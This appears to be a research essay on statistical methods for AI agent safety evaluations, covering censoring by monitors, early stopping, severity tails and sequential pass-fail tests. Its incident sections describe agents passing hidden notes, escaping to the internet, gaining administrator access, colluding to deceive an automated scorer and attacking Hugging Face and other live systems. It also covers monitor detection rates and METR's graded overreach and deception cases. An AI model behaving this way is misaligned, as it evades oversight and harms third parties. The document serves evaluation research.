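Here a is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden on a given attempt, and b is the chance that the environment fails to block it. A blocked try doesn't end the run. An agent that tries on 10% of attempts and succeeds in one try out of ten has the same escape rate as one that tries on 1% of attempts and always succeeds, but the first would be much more dangerous in a less secure environment. The values of a and b describe an agent in a particular setting, since it may try less often after being blocked a few times, or more often if it notices a weakness.

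Evaluators who count only successful violations can miss most of the relevant behaviour. In one evaluation that Bouke reviewed, a model tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open-weight models a simulated bank account and a rule against transfers above $1,000. When the software blocked prohibited transfers, Llama 3.1 tried to make one in 82% of the scenarios that involved some arithmetic. In a version that allowed these transfers, the model made a prohibited transfer in 41%.

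Yu and colleagues took the 82% and the 41% from two versions of the test, and nothing was supposed to block the agent in the version that produced the 41%. Bouke treats the figures as tries and successes from the same runs, which would make b one half. Because they come from different versions, the gap between them isn't a clean measure of how often the environment let an attempt succeed.

To estimate the model's rates from logs, an evaluator has to meet three conditions. The budget must be fixed in advance and not depend on how the run is going. The definition of an attempt must also be fixed in advance and stay the same throughout. Finally, to separate a from b, the evaluator needs either an environment with a known response to forbidden actions or a record of both blocked and successful tries. Bouke adds that an agent that knows its budget may behave differently as the end approaches.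 The estimates would still be valid for that budget, but not for a longer or shorter one.

### One log, two estimates

Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 runs of up to 20 attempts each. At every attempt, a run that is still going has a 2% chance of ending in a violation and an 8% chance of being stopped by a monitor. No run ends early for any other reason. We would expect about 176 runs to end in a violation, 703 to be stopped by the monitor and 122 to complete all 20 attempts without either.

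The evaluator could summarise this log with either of two standard estimates. The *Aalen–Johansen* estimate gives the share of runs that actually end in a violation. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) explain the calculation in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*. The analyst works out the chance that a run is still going before each attempt, counting every kind of ending, then multiplies that chance by the violation rate at the attempt and adds up the results across attempts. For instance, 81% of runs are still going before attempt 3, and 2% of those end in a violation there, which adds 1.6 percentage points to the total.

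The *Kaplan–Meier* estimate from the first section uses the same violation rates but treats the monitor's stops as censoring, which puts the share of runs that fail within k attempts at 1 − 0.98^k. The two estimates start together and then separate:

| Attempt | Runs still going before it | Violations at it | Monitor stops at it | Aalen–Johansen so far | Kaplan–Meier so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
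| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 900 | 18 | 72 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 810 | 16 | 65 | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 387 | 8 | 31 | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 135 | 3 | 11 | 17.6% | 33.2% |

The difference at the end comes from the 703 stopped runs. The Aalen–Johansen estimate correctly counts them as runs without a violation. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that they would have failed at the same rate as the runs that continued, which adds about 157 unobserved violations to the 176 in the log.

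Medical statisticians often describe the Kaplan–Meier figure as too high. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* explains that it overestimates the true probability because it treats people as still at risk when they no longer are. This criticism is right if the goal is to know how often the event actually happens. But according to *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, the Kaplan–Meier figure represents the risk "as if nothing else could happen before", and for some purposes that is the risk of interest. A company should use 17.6% if it will deploy the agent with the same monitor. If it will deploy the agent without the monitor, it needs to know how often the agent would fail if the monitor didn't stop any runs, and 33.2% estimates that only if the monitor's stops had nothing to do with how the runs were going.

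If the rates are constant, the evaluator can also choose a limit on attempts. With the monitor running, the limit would have to be six attempts to keep the share of runs with a violation below 10%. If a share of 20% or more is acceptable, any limit would do, because the share can never exceed 20%.

Competing events can make one system look safer than another for the wrong reason. Suppose a new version of the agent still violates the rules on 2% of attempts, but its ordinary behaviour looks more suspicious, so the monitor now stops it on 18% of attempts. The share of runs ending in a violation falls from 17.6% to 9.9%. That reduction is real with this monitor in place, but the new agent would be no safer without the monitor. Young and colleagues call the first comparison the total effect and the second the direct effect. They also warn that comparing per-attempt rates doesn't generally solve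 the problem, because the two versions may leave different kinds of run still going, as happened with the fragile and robust prompts in the previous section.

### Why the log can't choose

The 33.2% relies on the assumption that the stopped runs were no more and no less dangerous than the others. Suppose instead that the monitor steps in only when the agent's next action would be a violation. The agent would then be trying to violate the rules at 10% of attempts, with the monitor catching four tries in five. At the opposite extreme, every run that the monitor stopped would have stayed clean to the end. These monitors would all produce the same log:

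| Which runs the monitor stops | Stopped runs that would have failed | Share of runs that would fail without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Only runs that would have stayed clean | 0 of 703 | 17.6% |
| Runs chosen at random | 157 of 703 | 33.2% |
| Only runs about to go wrong | 703 of 703 | 87.8% |

Collecting more runs would make the 17.6% more precise but wouldn't narrow the range. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved more generally that for any pattern of endings researchers observe, some model with independent risks reproduces it exactly. Researchers had been reassured when independent models matched their data, but an independent model would fit even if the risks were strongly linked.

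Wrongly assuming that causes of failure are independent can produce a large error. In Tsiatis's example, an animal faces two linked causes of death. With one choice of parameters, it would have a 37% chance of surviving to age 10 if only the first cause existed. A researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14%, even with perfect data.

The same problem limits what evaluators can do with Bouke's formula. The formula correctly describes the runs as they happened. But if we set the monitor's rate d to zero to predict what would happen without the monitor, the formula gives 33.2%, which assumes that the violation rate would stay at 2%. The estimation conditions don't test that assumption.

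*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which data on individual characteristics overturn the impossibility result. For an agent, these characteristics might include the type of task or the tools available in each run. The analyst must still assume a particular form for the effect of these characteristics on failure times, but this assumption may be easier to defend than the one it replaces.

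A more modest approach is to report a range. *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) uses a single ratio, which is the failure rate a stopped run would have had after its stopping point divided by the failure rate in runs that are still going. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 0 gives the lower extreme, and a very large ratio comes close to the upper one. In the invented test, a ratio of a half gives 26%, 2 gives 45%, and 5 gives 66%. An evaluator who is confident that the ratio lies between a half and 2 can report 26% to 45%, which is much more useful than 18% to 88%.

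Slud and Rubinstein found that the Kaplan–Meier estimate was often close to the truth when failure and censoring were linked only through differences between groups of patients. It was clearly wrong when censoring was heavy and closely tied to risk. In one of their examples, about two thirds of patients left observation early, and the groups with the highest death rates left fastest. When 20% of patients were still alive, the estimate was 31%. When the groups with the lowest death rates left fastest instead, the estimate was 9%. The monitor in the invented test stops 70% of runs, and any useful monitor will stop riskier tasks more often, so an evaluator should expect the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the failure probability to be too low there.

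### How monitors pick the runs they stop

Tests of monitors offer some evidence about where in the range the truth lies. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) used language models to write records of coding agents at work. In some records, the agent breaks the rules at a known step. The researchers measured when each of several monitors first raised an alarm. Their main test used 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones.

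One monitor checked each step against 847 patterns of suspicious code. It raised an alarm in 86% of the bad runs, but also in 78% of the clean ones. In the bad runs, its alarms came five steps before the violation on average, and more than three quarters of them came while the agent was still doing legitimate work. If an alarm had ended the run, the log would have shown no violation for about 70 of the 108 bad runs.

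Another monitor, a language model acting as a judge, raised an alarm in 95% of the bad runs and 6% of the clean ones. About 93% of its alarms in bad runs came at or after the violation, so it would have ended few of those runs before the violation occurred.

Felicia and colleagues also estimated how often an alarm would be right if 8.1% of all runs were bad. They got 9% for the pattern checker, hardly better than picking runs at random, and 60% for the judge. Because the pattern checker stops good and bad runs almost indiscriminately, an evaluator could treat its stops as independent censoring without much harm. The judge is a much better safeguard because most of the runs it stops are bad, but this also makes the independence assumption fail. In the invented test, the Kaplan–Meier estimate implies that 22% of the stopped runs would have gone wrong. If the true figure were 60%, about 60%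 of all runs would fail without the monitor, not 33%.

These numbers may not hold for a different test. On a larger set of runs, the ranking reversed, with the pattern checker raising false alarms in 19% of clean runs and the judge in 36%. The researchers attribute the reversal to the clean runs in that set, which came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns. The writing models also had instructions to break the rules at a particular step, whereas a real agent may drift towards a violation and show earlier signs.

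### Ending a run because its outcome seems clear

To save money, evaluators sometimes stop runs early and use a predicted outcome instead. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on past runs of other agents on the same benchmark. One detects signs of success and the other detects signs of failure, such as repeating the same edit after the same error message. The run ends as soon as either classifier's confidence is high enough, and the predicted result goes into the score.

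On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the method stopped about 35% of runs and saved 26% of all steps. Its predictions were right for 95% of the stopped runs, and the agents' scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. Only three of the 16 agents shifted in rank, each by one place. This is an extreme case of informative stopping, since the method ends a run because of how it is going. It works here because the researchers had complete runs for training the classifiers and checking the predictions.

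The errors don't always cancel out. On another benchmark, the researchers ranked agents using only the failure classifier, which can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse. Scores fell by two points on average, and one agent's fell by 4.6. The success classifier also did worse with unfamiliar agents. When its training data contained no runs from the tested agent's software framework, only 69% of its predictions of success were correct at the chosen setting.

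These tests measured capability, and the method would work poorly for rare violations. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a classifier that always predicts "no violation" is right 99% of the time and finds nothing. A safety evaluator also cares about the steps that the method skips. In one of the paper's examples, an agent made the correct fix at step 23 of 45 and spent the rest of the run testing it. Stopping at step 23 would have given the right score in about half the steps, but the evaluator would have missed anything harmful the agent did in the last 22. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for comparing versions during development and say that published scores should still come from complete runs.

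### What published evaluations record

Few published evaluations contain enough information to separate these endings. Bouke audited 102 multi-step agent-safety evaluations dated from January 2025 to September 2026, asking whether each recorded what the model needs:

| What the evaluation does | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records effects outside the allowed scope, or violations of the task's specification | 87 |
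| Treats a safe stop as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Does both | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked from successful attempts, at least in part | 23 |
| Releases step-by-step records, at least in part | 26 |
| Does not separate running out of budget from failure | 79 |

None of the 102 evaluations recorded everything the full model requires. If an evaluator groups runs that used up their budget with runs that failed, a reader can't work out how many runs were still going at each attempt, and so can't calculate a per-attempt rate. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, so their rates can't be compared directly. Bouke proposes a reporting standard to fill these gaps.

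A study of whether agents behave differently when they reason for longer came closest to complete reporting. It released 840 runs, fixed the budgets at 20 and 32 turns, counted budget exhaustion separately, and recorded blocked as well as successful attempts. But it had no category for agents that chose to stop.

The individual counts are less certain than they look. Bouke read the main source in full for only 67 of the evaluations. A second coder independently answered the same questions for a sample of 30 and agreed with Bouke only 73% to 77% of the time on whether an evaluation distinguished blocked attempts, separated budget exhaustion or released its records. Cohen's kappa for these questions was between 0.31 and 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original material, including every one known to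 release step-by-step records. The other 52 entries depend on a single reading.

Bouke calculates that treating partial and unclear answers differently could raise the 79 to 90 or lower the 23 to 11. The 79 could also be too high because Bouke counted an evaluation as not separating budget exhaustion if its paper didn't mention the distinction, and some researchers may have recorded it in their logs. The finding that no evaluation records everything is more robust, since it holds even under the most generous reading of the unclear answers, but recording everything is a demanding standard. An evaluator who only wants the share of runs that ended in a violation, under the monitor and budget actually used, can count them without estimating any of the other rates.

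## What does stopping hide about how bad failures get?

A count of runs that ended in a violation gives the same weight to an agent that opened a forbidden file and one that broke into another company's servers. Judging the danger also requires knowing how severe the violations were and how severe they would have become. Halted runs can give a fair picture of a typical violation, but they understate the worst violation in a full run and can't show whether an agent's later violations are more severe than its first.

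### Four measures of severity

Suppose an evaluator scores the harm from every violation, and an agent commits three in a full run, with harms of 2, 1 and 40 units. We can describe how bad the run was in four ways:

| Quantity | Full run | Same run, halted at the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a typical violation (here, the average) | 14.3 | 2 |
| Worst violation in the run | 40 | 2 |
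| Total harm of the run | 43 | 2 |
| Catastrophic run (any violation of 30 units or more) | Yes | No |

Over many runs, the last row becomes the probability that a run is catastrophic. A company that pays for the damage will care most about total harm, while a regulator worried about disasters will care more about that probability. A single run can mislead by chance, so we need to know which of these quantities halting distorts on average.

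### When the first violation is a fair sample

Let Y be the severity of an attempt, which is zero if nothing goes wrong, and let u be the threshold above which a violation ends the run. We assume the severities are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every attempt draws from the same distribution whatever happened before. Each attempt then has the same probability p of crossing the threshold.

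As before, the chance that the first violation comes at attempt k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. The chance that it comes then and is also worse than some level x is (1 − p)^(k−1) × P(Y > x). Dividing the second by the first gives

P(first violation is worse than x) = P(Y > x) / p

This is also the share of all violations above the threshold u that are worse than x. The first violation is therefore a fair sample of them, because the halting rule depends on whether severity passes u, not by how much.

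The other three quantities still come out too low. The hypothetical agent from earlier commits a violation on 2% of attempts in runs of up to 50, and we can suppose that one violation in ten is catastrophic. About 64% of halted runs record a violation, so 6.4% record a catastrophe. In full runs, the agent causes a catastrophe on 0.2% of attempts, so 1 − 0.998^50, or 9.5%, of runs contain at least one. Halting therefore hides a third of the catastrophic runs, because an ordinary violation ends them before the catastrophe occurs. The share of catastrophes among the recorded violations is still correct at 10%.

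If an ordinary violation does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 100, halted runs record an average of 6.9 units. In full runs, the worst violation averages 10.1 units and the total harm averages 10.9.

The gap is wider for agents that fail more often. If an agent commits violations on 10% of attempts, 9.9% of halted runs would record a catastrophe, compared with 39.5% of full runs.

An evaluator can correct for this if the assumption holds. The halted runs give the right violation rate (2%) and the right catastrophic share (10%), and multiplying them gives the 0.2% needed to calculate the 9.5%.

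Differences between prompts can alter the result even if no prompt changes during a run. In the earlier example with 500 fragile and 500 robust prompts, suppose failures on fragile prompts are always mild and failures on robust ones are always catastrophic. Over ten attempts per prompt, about 5% of all failures in full runs would be catastrophic. In halted runs the share would be about 10%, because each fragile prompt can contribute only its first mild failure.

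### Four futures for the same log

Now suppose the agent changes after its first violation. It still commits violations on 2% of attempts, but 30% of the later violations are catastrophic instead of 10%. The share of full runs with a catastrophe rises from 9.5% to 15.2%, but the halted log stays the same, as it did for the three agents compared earlier.

The table compares this agent with three others that would also produce the same halted log:

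| What the agent does after its first violation | Share of all violations that are catastrophic | Runs with a catastrophe | Average harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits no more violations | 10% | 6.4% | 6.9 |
| Carries on as before | 10% | 9.5% | 10.9 |
| Violates as often, but 30% are catastrophic | 17% | 15.2% | 18.1 |
| Causes a catastrophe on the next attempt, then behaves well | 55% | 62.9% | 69.8 |

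To choose between these rows, an evaluator needs evidence about what agents do after a first violation. Recent incidents provide some.

### When one violation prepares the next

An agent's later violations may be worse because earlier ones made them possible, as when Mythos 5 created a false account in AISI's tests before submitting malicious code. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a longer build-up over two months and many separate runs. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed used a shared store of software packages to leave a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from these notes. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the store.

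OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, restricted what agents could do with the store, and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Agents then set up a new message board, found another way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

If OpenAI had suspended all this work at the first note, it would have seen only an agent asking for a missing file. Ending only that agent's run would have left the note in place for others to find. According to OpenAI, the research model that found the new way of passing messages had been trained while the first message board existed. It could also have learned the habit there, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

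Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July message board, which about 1,200 agents used. In the first hours, most messages were about finding valid solutions to the assigned tasks, but by 10 July most were about deceiving the automated scorer. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 of them took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's main phase, more than 90% quickly joined in.

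Ending each run at its first message to another agent would have produced a log of unauthorised communication, much of it about legitimate work. Nobody could have used that log to estimate how many of the agents would join an attack three days later. Stopping the runs there would probably also have prevented the attack, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they probably could not have reached alone.

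These cases show that escalation happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because a company has little reason to publish a technical report about agents that left a few notes and went back to work. Escalation also doesn't continue indefinitely. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

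### When a mild failure ends the run first

Stopping a run at any failure can hide grave failures, because mild failures act as competing events that can end the run before a grave one occurs. Suppose an agent fails mildly on 10% of attempts and catastrophically on 0.2%, and each run allows up to 50 attempts. If only a catastrophe ends a run early, 9.5% of runs will record one. If any failure ends the run, the average run lasts about ten attempts and only 2.0% of runs record a catastrophe.

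The strict rule can also penalise improvement. Suppose a new version fails mildly on only 1.8% of attempts and is otherwise unchanged. Its runs last longer, so 6.4% of them now end in a catastrophe. The new version looks three times as dangerous as the old one, although its chance of a catastrophe on each attempt is the same. Dividing catastrophes by attempts would give 0.2% for both versions, as long as mild failures and catastrophes are unrelated and the rate doesn't change late in a run.

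Direct evidence of this masking is hard to find, but there is good evidence that mild failures are common enough to cause it. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks. An agent that fails this way may never reach the steps where it could do real damage.

Bouke cites a study of coding agents working under strict permissions, in which the software blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials. If an evaluator had counted the first blocked action as a violation and ended each of those trials there, no one would have seen whether the agent accepted the refusal or looked for a way around it.

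A mild first sign can also lead staff to misjudge what has already happened. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning its internal network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scan to a cyber evaluation and found the message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents had obtained administrator access the day before, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July, after the heavy traffic had made the package store unavailable. Stopping on 27 June would have been safer, but if staff had then looked no further, they would have recorded a network scan and some unauthorised messages and missed the more serious breach.

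### When the agent would have stopped by itself

Halting can make an agent look worse than it is if the agent would have fixed its mistake. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in ten runs and, if allowed to continue, would restore them from a backup in eight. If the evaluator halts each run at the deletion, the log will show ten losses, although only two would have lasted. If the harm were irreversible, as when an agent publishes a password, the evaluator would learn nothing more by waiting.

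Three incidents in Anthropic's own cyber evaluations show how differently models can behave after the same kind of violation. In each, a Claude model attacked a real organisation's systems during a test. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but dismissed them, treating a system date in 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. An unreleased test model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. If Anthropic had ended each run at the first intrusion, the logs would not have recorded this difference.

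Bouke looked for such behaviour in 22 incident reports. In 13, the agent carried on, and five contain no mention of stopping. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. Bouke's model ends at the first action that has a forbidden effect, so it can't represent an agent that stops afterwards. Bouke therefore proposes that evaluators add a field to each log for any later detection, recovery or stop.

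These agents stopped attacking, but the reports don't describe them repairing what they had done. Stopping still matters for estimating severity, because if an agent reliably stops after its first violation, the first row of the table above applies, and an evaluator who adjusts the estimate from 6.4% to 9.5% will make it worse.

Simulations may not show which row is right, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Some did in the simulations based on AISI's incident. Anthropic tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, and only after they had stated that the environment was simulated.

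### Estimating harm beyond the worst on record

Even with full runs, the worst violation on record is rarely the worst possible. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for floods and financial losses, extrapolates from the largest observations to larger ones that nobody has seen yet. A common method keeps only the observations above a high threshold and studies how far they exceed it. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that such an excess is greater than x is approximately

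(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values are relatively likely. If ξ is negative, severity has an upper limit. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes an exponential decline.

When the threshold is low, moderate events dominate the estimate and we may learn little about extreme ones, but a high threshold leaves little data. In *Bayesian spatial extreme value analysis of maximum temperatures in County Dublin, Ireland* (2019), raising the threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut the median number of usable hot spells per location from 152 to 40. The researchers accepted the loss because lower thresholds failed to capture the most extreme temperatures.

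In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) suggest having at least 20 or so observations above the threshold, and warn that the standard estimates can be badly biased in small samples. Twenty is enough to fit the curve but not to extrapolate far. With a true ξ of 0.2, their large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.27, so a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. If σ is 1, the excess that only one observation in a thousand surpasses is about 15 at the true ξ, but it would be below 3 at the low end of the interval and above 200 at the high end.

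Halting makes the shortage worse. To record 20 catastrophes in the main example, an evaluator would need about 315 halted runs but only 200 full ones. Halting also keeps the wrong observation for some purposes. Belzile and Davison explain that researchers traditionally kept the largest event from each cluster of extreme events. A halted run keeps the first, which will tend to be milder than the largest if the agent escalates.

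Rough severity grades cause a further difficulty, since the formula assumes a continuous scale. One application to language models avoids this by measuring probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability q that each query would produce a particular harmful output, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

Jones and colleagues assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for a warning but loose, since a forecast of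 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. They caution that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation. The forecasts also measure how likely a harmful output is, not how much harm it does.

This method would fail on data from halted searches if the evaluator used the exaggerated 1/T estimate described earlier. Among 1,000 queries that each have a 1% chance of producing the harmful output, about ten would produce it on the first try and receive an estimate of 100%, and the evaluator would fit the line to those ten.

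Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) get better estimates in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful queries, they could reliably predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and so far they have tested it only on single exchanges, not on agents.

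Evaluators can also search for severe cases directly instead of extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that scores each response for severity, keeps the prompts behind the worst fraction, and generates new prompts from them whose responses must be at least as severe. It repeats this with a higher threshold each time. Suppose evaluators keep the worst tenth in each of two rounds, and 30 of the 100 prompts in the final set pass the target severity. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Direct sampling would need about 10,000 prompts to find 30 such cases, and this method needs about 300. However, the prompts in later rounds resemble one another, so each provides less information.

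The method depends on continuing past each threshold, so an evaluator who stopped at the first bad response could not use it. Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but endanger nobody. Their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

### METR's severity scale

Extreme value methods need many comparable measurements, but agent misconduct has so far produced mostly individual cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, scoring each for *overreach* and *deception*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of an isolated test environment. Deception covers the steps it took to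 avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers are for agents that got around routine security or monitoring, and the top tier is for those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier. It ranks overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

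METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

Early stopping lowers the grades such a scale can record. An agent can resist an investigation only if it is still running when the investigation begins, and an automatic halt at the first violation would end the run before then.

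The 44 incidents are also a selective sample. Eighteen came from METR's own capability evaluations, where METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes rather than how its models behave. We also can't conclude that about one incident in nine could fool a careful user, because nobody knows how many incidents the 44 were drawn from.

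METR warns that it "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents" that companies didn't report or didn't catch. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it first collected the incidents, participating companies could redact or anonymise their private information, or withdraw without any public notice before approving its use. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Agents had therefore behaved at least as badly by then as the worst incident in the collection shows, and possibly worse.

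## Can a test that stops at the first failure support a pass-or-fail decision?

A test that stops at the first failure can show that a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit, but only if the system completes the test without failing. If it fails, the evaluator learns little, because a good system and a bad one can both fail once.

Deciding whether a rate is acceptable usually takes less data than estimating it. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, distinguishes rules that end a test once the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis from rules that end it once an estimate is precise enough. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), an evaluator needs about 58 sessions to decide whether an agent succeeds 85% or 95% of the time, while estimating its success rate can take 184 sessions to get within ten percentage points and 18,445 to get within one.

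### Passing without a failure

If the system again fails each attempt independently with probability p, it gets through n attempts without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001 needs an n that a system with a rate of exactly 0.001 would survive only 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

After n attempts with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works because ln(0.05) is about −3.

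Halting at the first failure costs nothing in this test, since a system that has failed once can no longer pass. But the test is hard on good systems. If the evaluator allows one failure, the test needs about 4,740 attempts to give the same confidence, and good systems pass it more often:

| True failure rate | Passes with no failures in 2,995 attempts | Passes with at most one in 4,740 |
|---|---|---|
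| 0.001 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.0005 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 74% | 92% |
| 0.00001 | 97% | 99.9% |

A system ten times safer than the limit fails the stricter test about a quarter of the time. The evaluator has to choose between the tests before starting. If they plan for 2,995 clean attempts, see one failure and then decide to continue to 4,740, a system with a failure rate of 0.001 has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

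A pass also narrows the failure rate only to somewhere between zero and 0.001. At 0.001, a model that handles a million similar requests would fail about 1,000 times. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure, which is why Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

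### What one failure says

Suppose the first failure comes at attempt 1,000. The obvious estimate of the failure rate is 0.001, though such estimates are too high on average, as we saw earlier. A 90% interval excludes the rates that would make this result surprising. With a rate of 0.003, a system would get through the first 999 attempts only 5% of the time. With a rate of 0.00005, it would fail by attempt 1,000 only 5% of the time. The interval runs from about 0.00005 to 0.003, so its upper end is about 58 times its lower end.

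This ratio is about the same wherever the first failure comes, except very early in the test. A first failure at attempt 10,000 gives an interval from about 0.000005 to 0.0003.

Such a wide interval can still settle some decisions. If the limit were 0.01, the evaluator could pass the system despite the failure, because the top of the interval is well below the limit. The result would be almost useless for a limit of 0.001, because the interval extends far above and below that limit.

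### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that examines the evidence after every attempt and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Suppose an evaluator wants to pass systems with a failure rate of 0.001 and fail those with a rate of 0.01, making the wrong decision about 5% of the time in each case. The evaluator keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the results would be from the bad system than from the good one:

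- A failure adds ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303.
- A clean attempt subtracts ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to AI agents and gives the stopping points as ln(β/(1 − α)) and ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the chance of failing a good system and β is the chance of passing a bad one. With both at 5%, the system passes when the score falls to −2.944 and fails when it reaches +2.944.

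A system that never fails therefore passes after 326 attempts. One failure adds only 2.303, so it can't fail the system by itself, even on the first attempt. It costs the system about 254 further clean attempts:

| Failures so far | Clean attempts needed to pass | When the latest failure ends the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | |
| 1 | 580 | Never |
| 2 | 835 | If it comes after 183 clean attempts or fewer |
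| 3 | 1,089 | If it comes after 437 clean attempts or fewer |

An evaluator who used the same 326 attempts but rejected any system at its first failure would wrongly reject 28% of systems with a failure rate of 0.001. Continuing after a failure reduces that error. If safety requires ending the run after a failure, the evaluator can continue counting in a new run, provided that the attempts are independent.

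A first failure can be decisive when the two rates are further apart. If the good rate were 0.0001 and the bad rate still 0.01, one failure would add 4.605 to the score, so a failure within the first 167 attempts would end the test.

Wald's test takes about 400 attempts on average for a good system, while a fixed-size test with the same two rates and error limits would need 628 and allow two failures. *AgentAssay* gives the example of an agent that should pass 90% of trials but might have dropped to 80%. By its figures, a fixed-size test needs 109 trials, while a sequential test averages 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 looks too low, since Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 trials in both cases, but that would still be about half as many as the fixed-size test needs.

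Wald's test limits how often a system with a failure rate of 0.01 or more will pass. A system with a rate of 0.003 could pass or fail, so passing doesn't show that the rate is 0.001 or less.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, although part of the guarantee can hold without independence. *agent-risk* (2026) describes a similar test for deciding whether an agent is still safe after a change. The test's limit on the chance of wrongly certifying a harmful agent holds as long as the chance of harm in each episode is at least the stated level, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The estimate of how often a safe agent will pass still requires independence.

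### Testing again after a repair

Developers usually repair a system after a serious failure, and the evaluator then has to decide how much the earlier attempts still count. Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testing had to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. A simulator produced demands that were statistically representative of real ones.

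If the software had failed once, 6,636 demands in total would have given the same confidence. But the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, however good its overall record, so any failure would end the test and lead to a repair. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and make it pass the original test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, which sounds cautious, but it also ignores the failure, which is evidence that the software or its developers may not be very good.

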